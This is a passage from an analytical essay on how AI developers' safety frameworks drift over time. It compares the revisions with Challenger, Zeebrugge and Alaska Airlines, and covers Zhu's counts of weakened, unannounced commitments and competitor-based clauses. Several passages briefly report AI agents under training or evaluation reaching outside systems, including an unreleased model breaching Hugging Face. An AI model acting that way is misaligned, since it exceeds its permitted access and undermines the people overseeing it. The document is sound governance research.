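According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first safety framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR, a research organisation, proposed the idea of such frameworks and so has an interest in their success, but its survey consists largely of quotations from them.

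Most frameworks depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Frameworks also describe how often the developer will test its models, who will review the results, and how it will protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, but only nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

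Developers write their own frameworks and decide when to change them. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews proposed changes. At Anthropic, under the version METR surveyed, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer proposed changes and the board approved them. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, describes the legal duties that now apply. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of any material change, to publish the new version with a justification. It also requires them to comply with their frameworks, but lets them decide most of the content. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must send each update to the EU's AI Office.

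### Two gaps that can move separately

A safety commitment can drift in Johnson's sense if a developer's safeguards do not keep pace with the risks of its current models. The models' new abilities play the part that changes in the market play for a firm. A developer's current commitments can also diverge from its original ones. If this happens gradually, it is a form of mission drift, in which an organisation moves away from its declared purpose, often towards what brings in money.

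Safeguards can fall behind even if nobody changes the framework. Suppose a developer promises to test its best model for dangerous abilities every six months. At first the model improves little between tests. Three years later it improves as much in six weeks as it once did in six months. Even though the developer still tests on schedule, customers may have a dangerous ability for months before anyone looks for it.

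A framework may also omit a danger that becomes important later. The Meta framework in METR's survey covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). If models began to act more independently, a developer with the shorter list could become less well protected without changing its framework.

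The reverse can happen too, because a developer may discover that it set a threshold too low. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, judges its models partly by their scores on coding tests. Its framework allows it to raise the threshold if public evidence shows that models above it can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. A higher threshold would look weaker, since fewer models would trigger the safeguards, but it would match the risk better if the evidence were sound. Magic's board must approve such a change, with advice from outside experts. This is a useful precaution because a company that wants to release a model has a motive to find reassuring evidence convincing.

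An outsider who sees only that a commitment has weakened therefore cannot tell whether the developer has become less careful or better informed. Zhu notes that Stelling and colleagues, in the most thorough assessment of the frameworks so far, reached much the same conclusion about frameworks without changelogs. A changelog would help, but a reader would still need evidence about the models to judge whether the change was justified.

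The word "drift" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. As described earlier, Sammut-Bonnici's encyclopedia entry uses "strategic drift" both for losing touch with the environment and for missing original objectives. Someone who says a developer's commitments have drifted could mean either, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### When following the market is the problem

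Suppose a developer drops a costly safety test because a competitor releases models faster without it. The developer has noticed a change in its market and responded, which Johnson's drifting firms fail to do. As a business strategy, the decision may suit the market. But while a strategy should usually change with the market, a safety commitment is most useful when the market gives the developer a reason to break it.

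A developer's environment also includes governments, and a developer can lose touch with governments while keeping up with its competitors. Sammut-Bonnici gives Microsoft as an example of such drift. The company focused on its products and paid too little attention to European competition regulators, who fined it three times between 2004 and 2008. An AI developer that weakened its safeguards to match its competitors, and then met a government determined to regulate, might be drifting in Johnson's sense after all, but because it had misjudged the regulators, not simply because it had abandoned its original promises.

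So Johnson's theory fits best where a developer's managers fail to recognise what their models can do. They might assume that the main danger is a user asking a chatbot for harmful instructions, and interpret every test result in that light. The theory fits poorly where managers understand both the risk and the market but yield to commercial pressure. Safety researchers have studied how that happens in other industries.

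### Moving towards the edge of safe operation

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the point beyond which an accident may happen. Managers press for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and staff look for easier methods to avoid overwork. People also vary how they do their jobs from day to day, and they tend to keep the variations that save money or effort. As a result, work gradually moves towards the third boundary.

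Jens Rasmussen, who worked at a Danish national laboratory, thought court reports on several disasters showed this movement. In one, a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Overloaded trucks, excess passengers, added equipment, the design of the berth and pressure to sail on time all contributed to the danger. These came from different departments and companies, each trying to control its own costs, and nobody making daily decisions could see how they combined.

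Drift can be hard to see in a well-protected system. If a plant has several defences against an accident, workers can breach one with no visible effect because the others still hold. The danger of one person's shortcut then depends on whether people elsewhere have taken shortcuts too. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to deteriorate over time under strong pressure on costs.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports a computer simulation that reproduces this behaviour. The result shows that Rasmussen's account is coherent, but it cannot show how often real organisations behave this way.

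Rasmussen considered three remedies. An organisation can add a wider safety margin, but people tend to adapt to it and use it up. It can run safety campaigns, but these work only while they continue to counter the pressure for efficiency. He preferred the third remedy, which is to identify the limits of safe operation and make them visible to the people doing the work.

Capability thresholds in a safety framework look like an attempt at this third remedy. But a ship capsizes at a certain load whatever limit its owner has written down, and engineers can calculate that load fairly well. AI developers are still estimating where the danger begins, and they can move the threshold when it becomes inconvenient.

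### How NASA came to accept a known fault

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains why competent people may not notice they are getting closer to an accident. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past rubber seals, called O-rings, in one of the booster rockets. The engineers who built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at liftoff.

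Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’* recounts that Vaughan first thought managers had knowingly gambled with lives. She changed her mind when she read the original records, which showed that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedures. She called what she found the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a breach of a safety norm as normal because no disaster has followed.

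Vaughan's *System Effects* explains how this happened to the engineers. They had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights, but a flight with damage might be followed by one with less damage or none, so they thought they had solved the problem. When something unprecedented happened, they thought it was unlikely to happen again. When damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Each safe return strengthened their belief that the fault was acceptable.

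Pressure to keep to the launch schedule also mattered, though not in every case. NASA stopped flights to repair clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not spend the time and money to study thoroughly an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. If AI developers behave similarly, they would probably act on an obviously dangerous test result and be less careful with an unclear one.

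Vaughan also asks why the people responsible for oversight did not intervene, even though they knew about the O-ring problem. She attributes this to structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work can hide how serious a problem is. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, but the higher levels relied on analysis by the engineers below, who had already judged the fault acceptable. NASA's own safety staff depended on the agency for money and could not run independent tests. An outside panel was independent but inspected too rarely.

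Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had been breaking off for years, and engineers had come to accept that too. The investigators found many of the same organisational causes. After Challenger, for instance, NASA had created a new safety office but had not given it the direct authority that the official inquiry recommended. Vaughan worked on the Columbia investigation, and the investigators used her account of Challenger for comparison, so the second disaster is not a fully independent test of her theory.

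Structural secrecy could also affect what an AI developer tells the public about a revised framework. Zhu reasons that the people who write the changelog will list the changes they intended and miss others, so they would leave out strengthened and weakened commitments about equally. A company that was keeping up appearances while its practice changed would leave out the weakened ones more often. A researcher can test the two explanations against published documents.

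### Small approved steps that add up

Sidney Dekker, a researcher on aviation safety, calls the gradual movement of an operation towards the limit of safety "drift into failure". *Why we need new accident models* illustrates it with an Alaska Airlines flight that crashed off California in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail wore out. In the 1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. The airline's interval was 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 by 1991 and 1,600 by 1994. In 1996 a new schedule set the interval in months instead of flight hours, at eight months, or about 2,550 hours for this airline.

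After 1985 no step lengthened the interval between greasings by more than 60 per cent, but by the end the airline was greasing the mechanism about an eighth as often as the manufacturer had first advised. Dekker argues that each extension made sense to the people who approved it. They worked in committees with representatives of manufacturers, airlines and regulators, and they compared each new interval with the last, which had apparently been safe.

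The longer interval may not fully explain the crash. Investigators found no evidence that the mechanism was adequately greased at its last scheduled service, perhaps because someone did the job badly or not at all, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without adequate grease. Similarly, the revisions to an AI developer's framework show what the developer promised, but not whether it did the work.

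An invented example shows how small revisions to a safety framework could add up. Suppose we could measure the protection a framework gives, starting at 100, and the developer revises it five times, each time keeping 90 per cent of the previous protection. The framework then gives 100 × 0.9⁵, or about 59. A reader who compares each version only with the one before it sees a loss of 10 per cent each time, although the total loss since the original is about 41 per cent.

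Whether a protection level of 59 is enough depends on the models. The table shows the remaining protection as a share of the protection the models require, assuming they required 100 at the start.

| Protection that the models require | Level required at the end | Framework never revised (100) | Framework revised five times (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 100 | 100% | 59% |
| Rises by 10% with each revision period | 161 | 62% | 37% |
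| Falls by 15% with each revision period | 44 | 225% | 133% |

The developer in the second row never changed its framework, yet it ends up with 62 per cent of the protection it needs, only slightly more than the developer in the first row, which weakened its framework five times. In the third row, the weakened framework still gives more protection than necessary. The original promise alone is therefore a poor standard for judging whether a developer is careful enough.

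The 59 per cent figure also assumes that every revision goes in the same direction. If two of the five had raised protection by 10 per cent instead, the framework would have finished at 88 per cent. The larger loss requires a persistent pressure, and the arithmetic does not show that one exists.

Comparing each version with a fixed starting point makes gradual change easier to see. For its biological and chemical weapons threshold, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. If it instead used the tools available at the time of each comparison, each new model might seem to add little to the one before, even as the total help grew.

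### The argument that AI developers are already drifting

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that these processes are at work in AI companies. They identify four mechanisms in research on past disasters and illustrate them with Challenger, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

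| Mechanism | In a past disaster | Claimed counterpart in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | With NASA's launch schedule slipping, engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe in order to stop it | Competition makes a test that might delay a release look like an obstacle |
| False assurance from prior success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | A model that passes its tests and causes no incident seems to confirm that both the model and the tests are good |
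| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island handled small faults informally, and the information did not reach people who could act on it | Concerns in the safety team may not influence the people who decide on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf | Developers define, run and enforce their own tests |

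According to Barkett and colleagues, a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift, because the procedures may gradually come to allow more risk. They also think AI companies are more exposed to drift than NASA or Boeing. Those organisations had established procedures or decades of experience with similar machines, while AI developers have to write their standards as they go.

The comparison with Boeing is the easiest to support, since the frameworks are public and developers write and apply their own rules. But "erosion" may be the wrong word, because independent oversight cannot erode if it was never strong, and Barkett and colleagues themselves describe AI governance as embryonic. The evidence for the other three mechanisms is more indirect. It includes the public resignations of safety researchers who said their companies put products first. These researchers had seen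 the companies from inside, but employees satisfied with the safety work had less reason to resign or speak out.

Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. Many organisations have deadlines, hierarchies and a good safety record and never have a disaster. Case studies of drifting firms have the same problem of hindsight.

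Barkett and colleagues also did not measure how any AI company's practice had changed. They acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that the resignations and revised frameworks could equally come from organisations learning under difficult conditions. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, compare AI incidents of 2026 with several theories of deviance, including Vaughan's. They could study only incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed, so they conclude that some of the theories are plausible in this setting but do not claim to have tested them causally. AI companies also differ from NASA in that many of their staff have read about these dangers and work on them full time. That might protect the companies, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough if the structure stays the same.

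Barkett and colleagues propose a way to distinguish learning from normalization of deviance. Revisions should follow new information about safety if developers are learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if they are normalizing deviance. They also expect normalization to make the language more permissive, but that is a weaker sign, because a developer that learns a threshold was too low will also loosen its language. Timing is more informative but can still be ambiguous, since a rival's new model puts pressure on a developer and may also reveal something about what such models can do. The clearest cases would be revisions that followed one type of event when the other had not happened.

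### Falling sales and silent safeguards

A drifting firm eventually gets a warning, because its customers leave. Cost-cutting can disguise the warning for years, but managers cannot prevent it by ignoring the market. A developer that weakens a safeguard may get no warning until there is a serious incident. Dekker describes this as an imbalance in feedback. The airline could immediately measure what it saved by greasing a part less often, but it could not easily measure how much safety it had given up.

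Suppose that weakening a safeguard doubles the chance of a serious incident from 1 to 2 per cent a year. The chance of five years without an incident falls only from 95 to 90 per cent. An observer who at first thought the safeguard equally likely to be still strong or weakened would, after five years without an incident, be about 51 per cent sure that it was strong. She would have learned almost nothing about the safeguard, while the developer would have had five years of faster releases.

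Developers can look for earlier signs by testing models before release, investigating near misses and bringing in outside auditors. They got warnings of this kind from the 2026 incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid describe, in which AI agents under training or evaluation reached outside systems.

But such signs help only if somebody looks for them regularly and keeps a record. Alaska Airlines tested the screw mechanism directly for wear, but over the years it also extended the interval between these tests, from 2,500 flight hours to about 9,550. At the last test, in 1997, the wear was exactly at the permitted limit. A later check gave a better reading, and the airline returned the aircraft to service without replacing the part. Technicians did not have to record the measurements, so nobody could see how fast the wear was increasing.

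Many commitments in a safety framework concern tests like this one. They cover, for example, what the developer will test for, how often, and whether outsiders will take part. A developer that weakens these commitments saves time but becomes less likely to discover that its other safeguards are no longer sufficient.

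## What do the revisions of AI safety frameworks show?

AI developers have weakened their existing safety commitments about three times as often as they have strengthened them. Even when they published an account of a revision, they clearly announced only about a third of the changes. Zhu found this by comparing successive versions of the same frameworks, commitment by commitment. But the result depends partly on how one counts, and weaker wording does not always mean weaker protection.

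### Comparing the versions

Zhu collected the public frameworks of twelve developers, 43 files in all. In nine cases the developer had replaced a file without changing the version number. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of their nineteen revisions. A commitment that lasted through several revisions counts once for each.

For each commitment in an older version, he looked for its counterpart in the next one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or had moved it to another document or to a section of non-binding recommendations. Then he listed the new commitments. He counted only material changes, not new wording with the same force. A change was material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose,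 or what follows from a test result. For example, Microsoft materially weakened a commitment when it went from promising to discuss improvements to its framework every six months to promising to do so at least every twelve.

Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Leaving out these 54 cases lowers the share of weakenings from 75 to 70 per cent, so this rule does not explain the result.

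### How often commitments became weaker

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The table gives Zhu's counts in order of date.

| Revision | Newer version | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| xAI, first to second draft | February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
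| OpenAI, beta to 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
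| Naver, a Korean internet company | July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 |

The 75 per cent figure excludes the last column, which shows the 173 new commitments developers made. When these are included, weakenings are about 48 per cent of all material changes, new commitments 36 per cent and strengthenings 16 per cent. Someone defending the developers could therefore say that slightly more than half of the changes added or strengthened a commitment.

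Both percentages give all commitments equal weight, although a promise to pause training matters more than a promise to hold a workshop, so neither measures how much protection the frameworks give. A third of the new commitments come from one document, Meta's framework of April 2026. The 75 per cent figure is the better guide to what happens to existing commitments, and the 48 per cent figure to the overall balance of changes.

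Most of the weakening Zhu found came in large rewrites. Two revisions by Anthropic and one by OpenAI account for 133 of the 230 cases. This doesn't look much like the change at Alaska Airlines, which lengthened its greasing interval a little at a time.

The smaller revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which Zhu traced as a separate check, weakened four commitments, added one and left 56 unchanged. xAI's revision of December 2025 strengthened three commitments and weakened one. Google DeepMind weakened more commitments than it strengthened in 2025 and did the opposite in 2026, which would be surprising if commercial pressure always had the same effect. But Zhu did not trace Anthropic's five other minor revisions, where small changes could have added up.

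### What weaker wording looks like

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. By this demanding standard, the developers had promised little to begin with. Two of them, xAI and Google DeepMind, published new versions during the study, so the researchers could compare the old and new wording.

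In its draft of February 2025, xAI committed to having its safeguards tested by outside red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. In August it said only that it "may" give vetted red teams unredacted copies of its publications. xAI also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately into a statement that it "may" do so.

The draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI dropped from the August version. Stelling and colleagues cite the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, which found that Grok 4, released by xAI in July, was already above the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The order of events suggests that xAI dropped a limit its product had passed, but doesn't prove it, because the limit was only in a draft and xAI may have had technical reasons to drop it. xAI gave no reasons, and Zhu found no public account of any of its four revisions.

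Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, through red-teaming and new analysis of threats. In version 3.0 of its framework, it said it might update them if monitoring after release made this seem necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils that helped govern the framework with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

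A third change is to Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, a model crossed it if progress accelerated substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0, for which Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions, compares progress with "historical rates" instead. The doubling was only an example, but the dates provided a useful fixed baseline, as does OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, mentioned earlier.

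Weaker wording may reflect learning. Stelling and colleagues add that a developer may have simplified the public document while its internal practice stayed the same or became stricter. The researchers also give fewer points for "may" than for "will", so a company that candidly stopped promising what it was unsure it could do would score lower.

A company's safety practice can be weaker or stronger than its published framework. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing test results. At OpenAI, practice appears to have moved ahead of the framework in 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said in August that it was rewriting the framework, which dated largely from 2023. This came after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems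 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research systems with no internet connection and safety reviews before each stage of development. This is the company's own account, but someone who read only its April 2025 framework would not know about these precautions.

### What the developers told their readers

Zhu judged whether a developer had disclosed a change by asking what a reader would learn if they saw only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. He called a change announced if this reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. He called it partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment or its group but not what had happened to it, and silent otherwise.

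Meta, for instance, disclosed a weakening in its changelog, where it said its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft described its move from six-monthly to yearly discussions as "adjusting the update cadence", which shows that the timing changed but not that the discussions became less frequent. In 2023, OpenAI promised to continue enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. In 2025 it kept only a clause on third-party evaluation at its discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

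Zhu gives two rates of silence:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

The strict rate is 64 per cent and the lenient rate is 30 per cent. Both rates cover 392 changes in the eight revisions for which a developer published an account, so they exclude xAI. The table divides the changes by direction, and some of its numbers are calculated from Zhu's totals.

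| Change | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) | 187 |
| Strengthened | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) | 54 |
| New | 57 (38%) | 53 (35%) | 41 (27%) | 151 |
| All | 140 (36%) | 134 (34%) | 118 (30%) | 392 |

Changes that a company does not announce can be large. In its first policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models or delay their release whenever it could not meet its own safety procedures. The 2024 version said that in such a case the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and it allowed temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause some training. Zhu could not find the change to the general promise in Anthropic's account of the revision.

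A long explanation can still omit or obscure most of a revision's changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but clearly identified only 28 of the 86 material changes. Developers that published more separate items tended to leave less out, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. A redline is a copy of the new text with every insertion and deletion marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions but not for version 3.0, its largest.

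*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the revision in the table above, promised a "sharper focus" and "stronger requirements", but Zhu found 30 weakenings and two strengthenings in the revision. The announcement did say that OpenAI would now handle the risk of AI persuasion outside the framework, and it listed five criteria for the risks that would stay inside, including that a risk must be severe and measurable. A reader would have learned about the main policy changes but not about most of the changes to individual promises.

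The rates depend partly on the unit counted. When Zhu counted sections of the framework instead of individual commitments, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. The announcements are therefore more useful to readers who want a general idea of a revision than to those who rely on a particular commitment.

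The judgements about what was announced are also the least reliable part of the study. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases himself, and his only other coders were versions of Claude, the language model made by Anthropic, whose own framework is in the sample. Two versions of Claude that had not taken part in the earlier coding checked fifty of the commitments. They agreed with Zhu almost completely on which changes were material. On whether a change was announced, agreement was only about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

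Most of these disagreements were about whether to code a case as announced or partly announced, and the coders' strict rates for the sample were within a few points of his. Zhu's re-examination of the disputed cases changed the lenient rate, previously 53 per cent, more than the strict rate, which fell from 67 to 64 per cent.

Zhu also did not measure any other industry. Banks or airlines may leave out just as much when they describe their revised policies, in which case the 64 per cent figure would reflect how organisations write summaries more than anything specific to AI developers.

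### Why weakenings are harder to find

On the strict reading, developers did not mention 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. Structural secrecy, described earlier, does not predict this gap, because it should hide both kinds of change about equally.

Zhu thinks decoupling is a better explanation. The term comes from research by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, and later by Nils Brunsson, on organisations that display one set of rules to outsiders but act differently. Such an organisation would say less about what it loosens. Structural secrecy may still explain why so many changes are only partly announced, since people tend to summarise a revision by theme and leave out individual commitments.

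Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may be enthusiastic about the new procedures they have designed. A team that has spent months on a new kind of risk report will probably write about the report and may hardly think about the old rule it replaced.

The gap is less secure than it appears, because it nearly disappears on the lenient reading, where developers were silent about 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings. Developers pointed to the right part of the framework about equally often in both cases, but they were less likely to say that a commitment had become weaker than that one had become stronger. A habit of describing changes in positive terms could produce this pattern. Under Zhu's rules, a developer that announces it has improved its safeguards has fully announced every strengthening of them, but only partly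 announced any weakening.

Much of the gap also comes from Google DeepMind, which fully announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. The strict rates for the other five developers are 65 per cent for weakenings and 59 per cent for strengthenings. The gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but four of those seven contain only two to four strengthenings each. Zhu's significance test (p = 0.022) treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share one account. He raises this objection himself when he compares narrative with itemised accounts.

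Zhu compared only documents, but decoupling also concerns what organisations do. To show it fully, a researcher would need to know whether the developers' safety work differed from their stated rules.

### A clause that spread

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces these clauses through the frameworks published by October 2025. Most of the researchers work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London.

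In its 2023 policy, Anthropic already said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Even then, it would do so only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a broader condition. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the United States government to regulate. The policy no longer required an emergency in which AI could help, or consultation beforehand.

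OpenAI had no such clause in 2023 and added one in April 2025. The clause's conditions are stricter in some ways. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI listed the new clause in its changelog.

Google DeepMind's history is harder to establish. According to Williams and colleagues, the company said in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower security provision for models no more capable than public ones with weaker protection. Stelling and colleagues say almost the reverse, that the February version had no marginal-risk provision and the September version introduced one for release decisions.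 Williams and colleagues seem to have counted any dependence on competitors, while Stelling and colleagues seem to have looked for explicit permission to weigh a model's risk against that of competitors' models. So careful readers can compare the same two versions and still disagree about whether a developer has loosened a commitment.

The developers' justification is reasonable but limited. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, a careful developer that refuses to give it spends time and money without making the world much safer. Anthropic called the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards in such a case "small". OpenAI said that a competitor's weak safeguards limit how much its own can reduce the danger.

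Williams and colleagues reply that a developer will rarely know enough to make this judgement. It would have to assess the capabilities of the competitor's model, although developers struggle to assess their own models. It would also have to know how good the competitor's safeguards are, and some of those are secret. A company that wants to release a model also has a motive to overrate the competitor's capabilities and underrate the competitor's safeguards.

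The argument also assumes that one unsafe model is about as dangerous as two. This may hold for a well-informed terrorist, who will use whichever model has weaker safeguards. It does not hold if he doesn't know about the competitor's model, or if the two models can help him with different parts of the work. It also fails for accidents. If a model gives harmful medical advice, each additional developer that removes a safeguard exposes more people to it. In an example from Williams and colleagues, two models that each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of control together make one about twice as likely as a single model would.

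Even perfect assessments could leave everyone worse off. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, after the story of a frog that does not notice the water slowly heating. Each developer accepts a small increase in risk that is defensible on its own, and nobody adds the increases together. If each of six developers twice makes a change that raises the total risk by 4 per cent, each of the twelve decisions looks minor, but together they raise the total risk by 60 per cent. The managers who dismissed one market signal after another made a similar mistake, but here the small steps are spread across several companies, and no single company is in a position to see the total.

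Standards could also collapse quickly if one careless developer lowers its safeguards and the others follow. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than such a competitor slows this down but does not prevent it, because a developer that always stays slightly better than the worst can still end up far below where it started.

The history of the clause fits mission drift better than Zhu's totals do. Anthropic turned an exception for emergencies into an ordinary condition within thirteen months, and OpenAI adopted a similar condition six months later. But Williams and colleagues studied the wording of these clauses, not decisions to use them, and a developer that never invoked its clause would not have lowered any safeguards under it. A clause that sets conditions in advance may also be safer than no clause, because a developer under pressure might otherwise drop its safeguards without any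 conditions.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. He calls this an enumeration duty.

California's law requires the published justification described earlier, which is less specific. The European Union's code of practice goes further. A company that signs it must assess its framework at least once a year and send updates to the AI Office within five business days, including a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a general summary can satisfy either rule. A developer could say that it has made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive, and give its reasons, without identifying any requirement it changed.

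The early evidence doesn't suggest that requiring companies to justify changes makes the changes easier to find. The strict rate of silence was 60 per cent in the three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67 per cent in the five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show what the law caused, especially as different companies made them.

The details matter because a developer can avoid breaking a commitment by revising it first. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. An auditor who has only the current text will accept every earlier weakening as normal, much as the airline's committees compared each greasing interval only with the previous one.

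Requiring developers to list the material changes in each revision would add little work, since they already have both versions. But the developer would be the first to decide which changes are material. A redline avoids this choice by marking every change, but it mixes punctuation fixes with weakened commitments. In the redlined revision that Zhu traced, six of the fifteen marked passages were editorial, and for two of the five material changes Anthropic did not say whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Developers could also follow the rule but still bury an important change in a long list.

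Anthropic already publishes some records of how its safety policy and goals change. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report, with separate entries on topics such as the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of safety goals that it has completed or meaningfully changed. One entry, on an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards, gives the goal as set in February 2026, the target date of January 2027, and the date in October when the company says it finished.

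A list of changes is much less useful if the old text is gone. In 2025 Meta replaced its first framework with a file that had the same version number but covered fewer models, and Zhu could show this only because the Internet Archive had kept the earlier file. Anthropic's separate compliance framework, written with California's law in mind, has an itemised changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site where it publishes them, so readers cannot check the changes it lists.

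## Were the large changes of 2026 drift, open choice or a response to crisis?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise, that the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

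### What Anthropic removed and what it added

Under the old policy, each capability threshold had a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic had described the second and third levels in detail but left the higher ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models they would cover.

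Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The most demanding safeguards are now in the second group, so Anthropic recommends them but does not promise to adopt them alone. Anthropic (2026) also introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, nonbinding goals, and Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress toward them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains what the models can do, how they might cause harm, what safeguards are in place, and how much risk remains. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances, though Anthropic said its models at the time did not require this.

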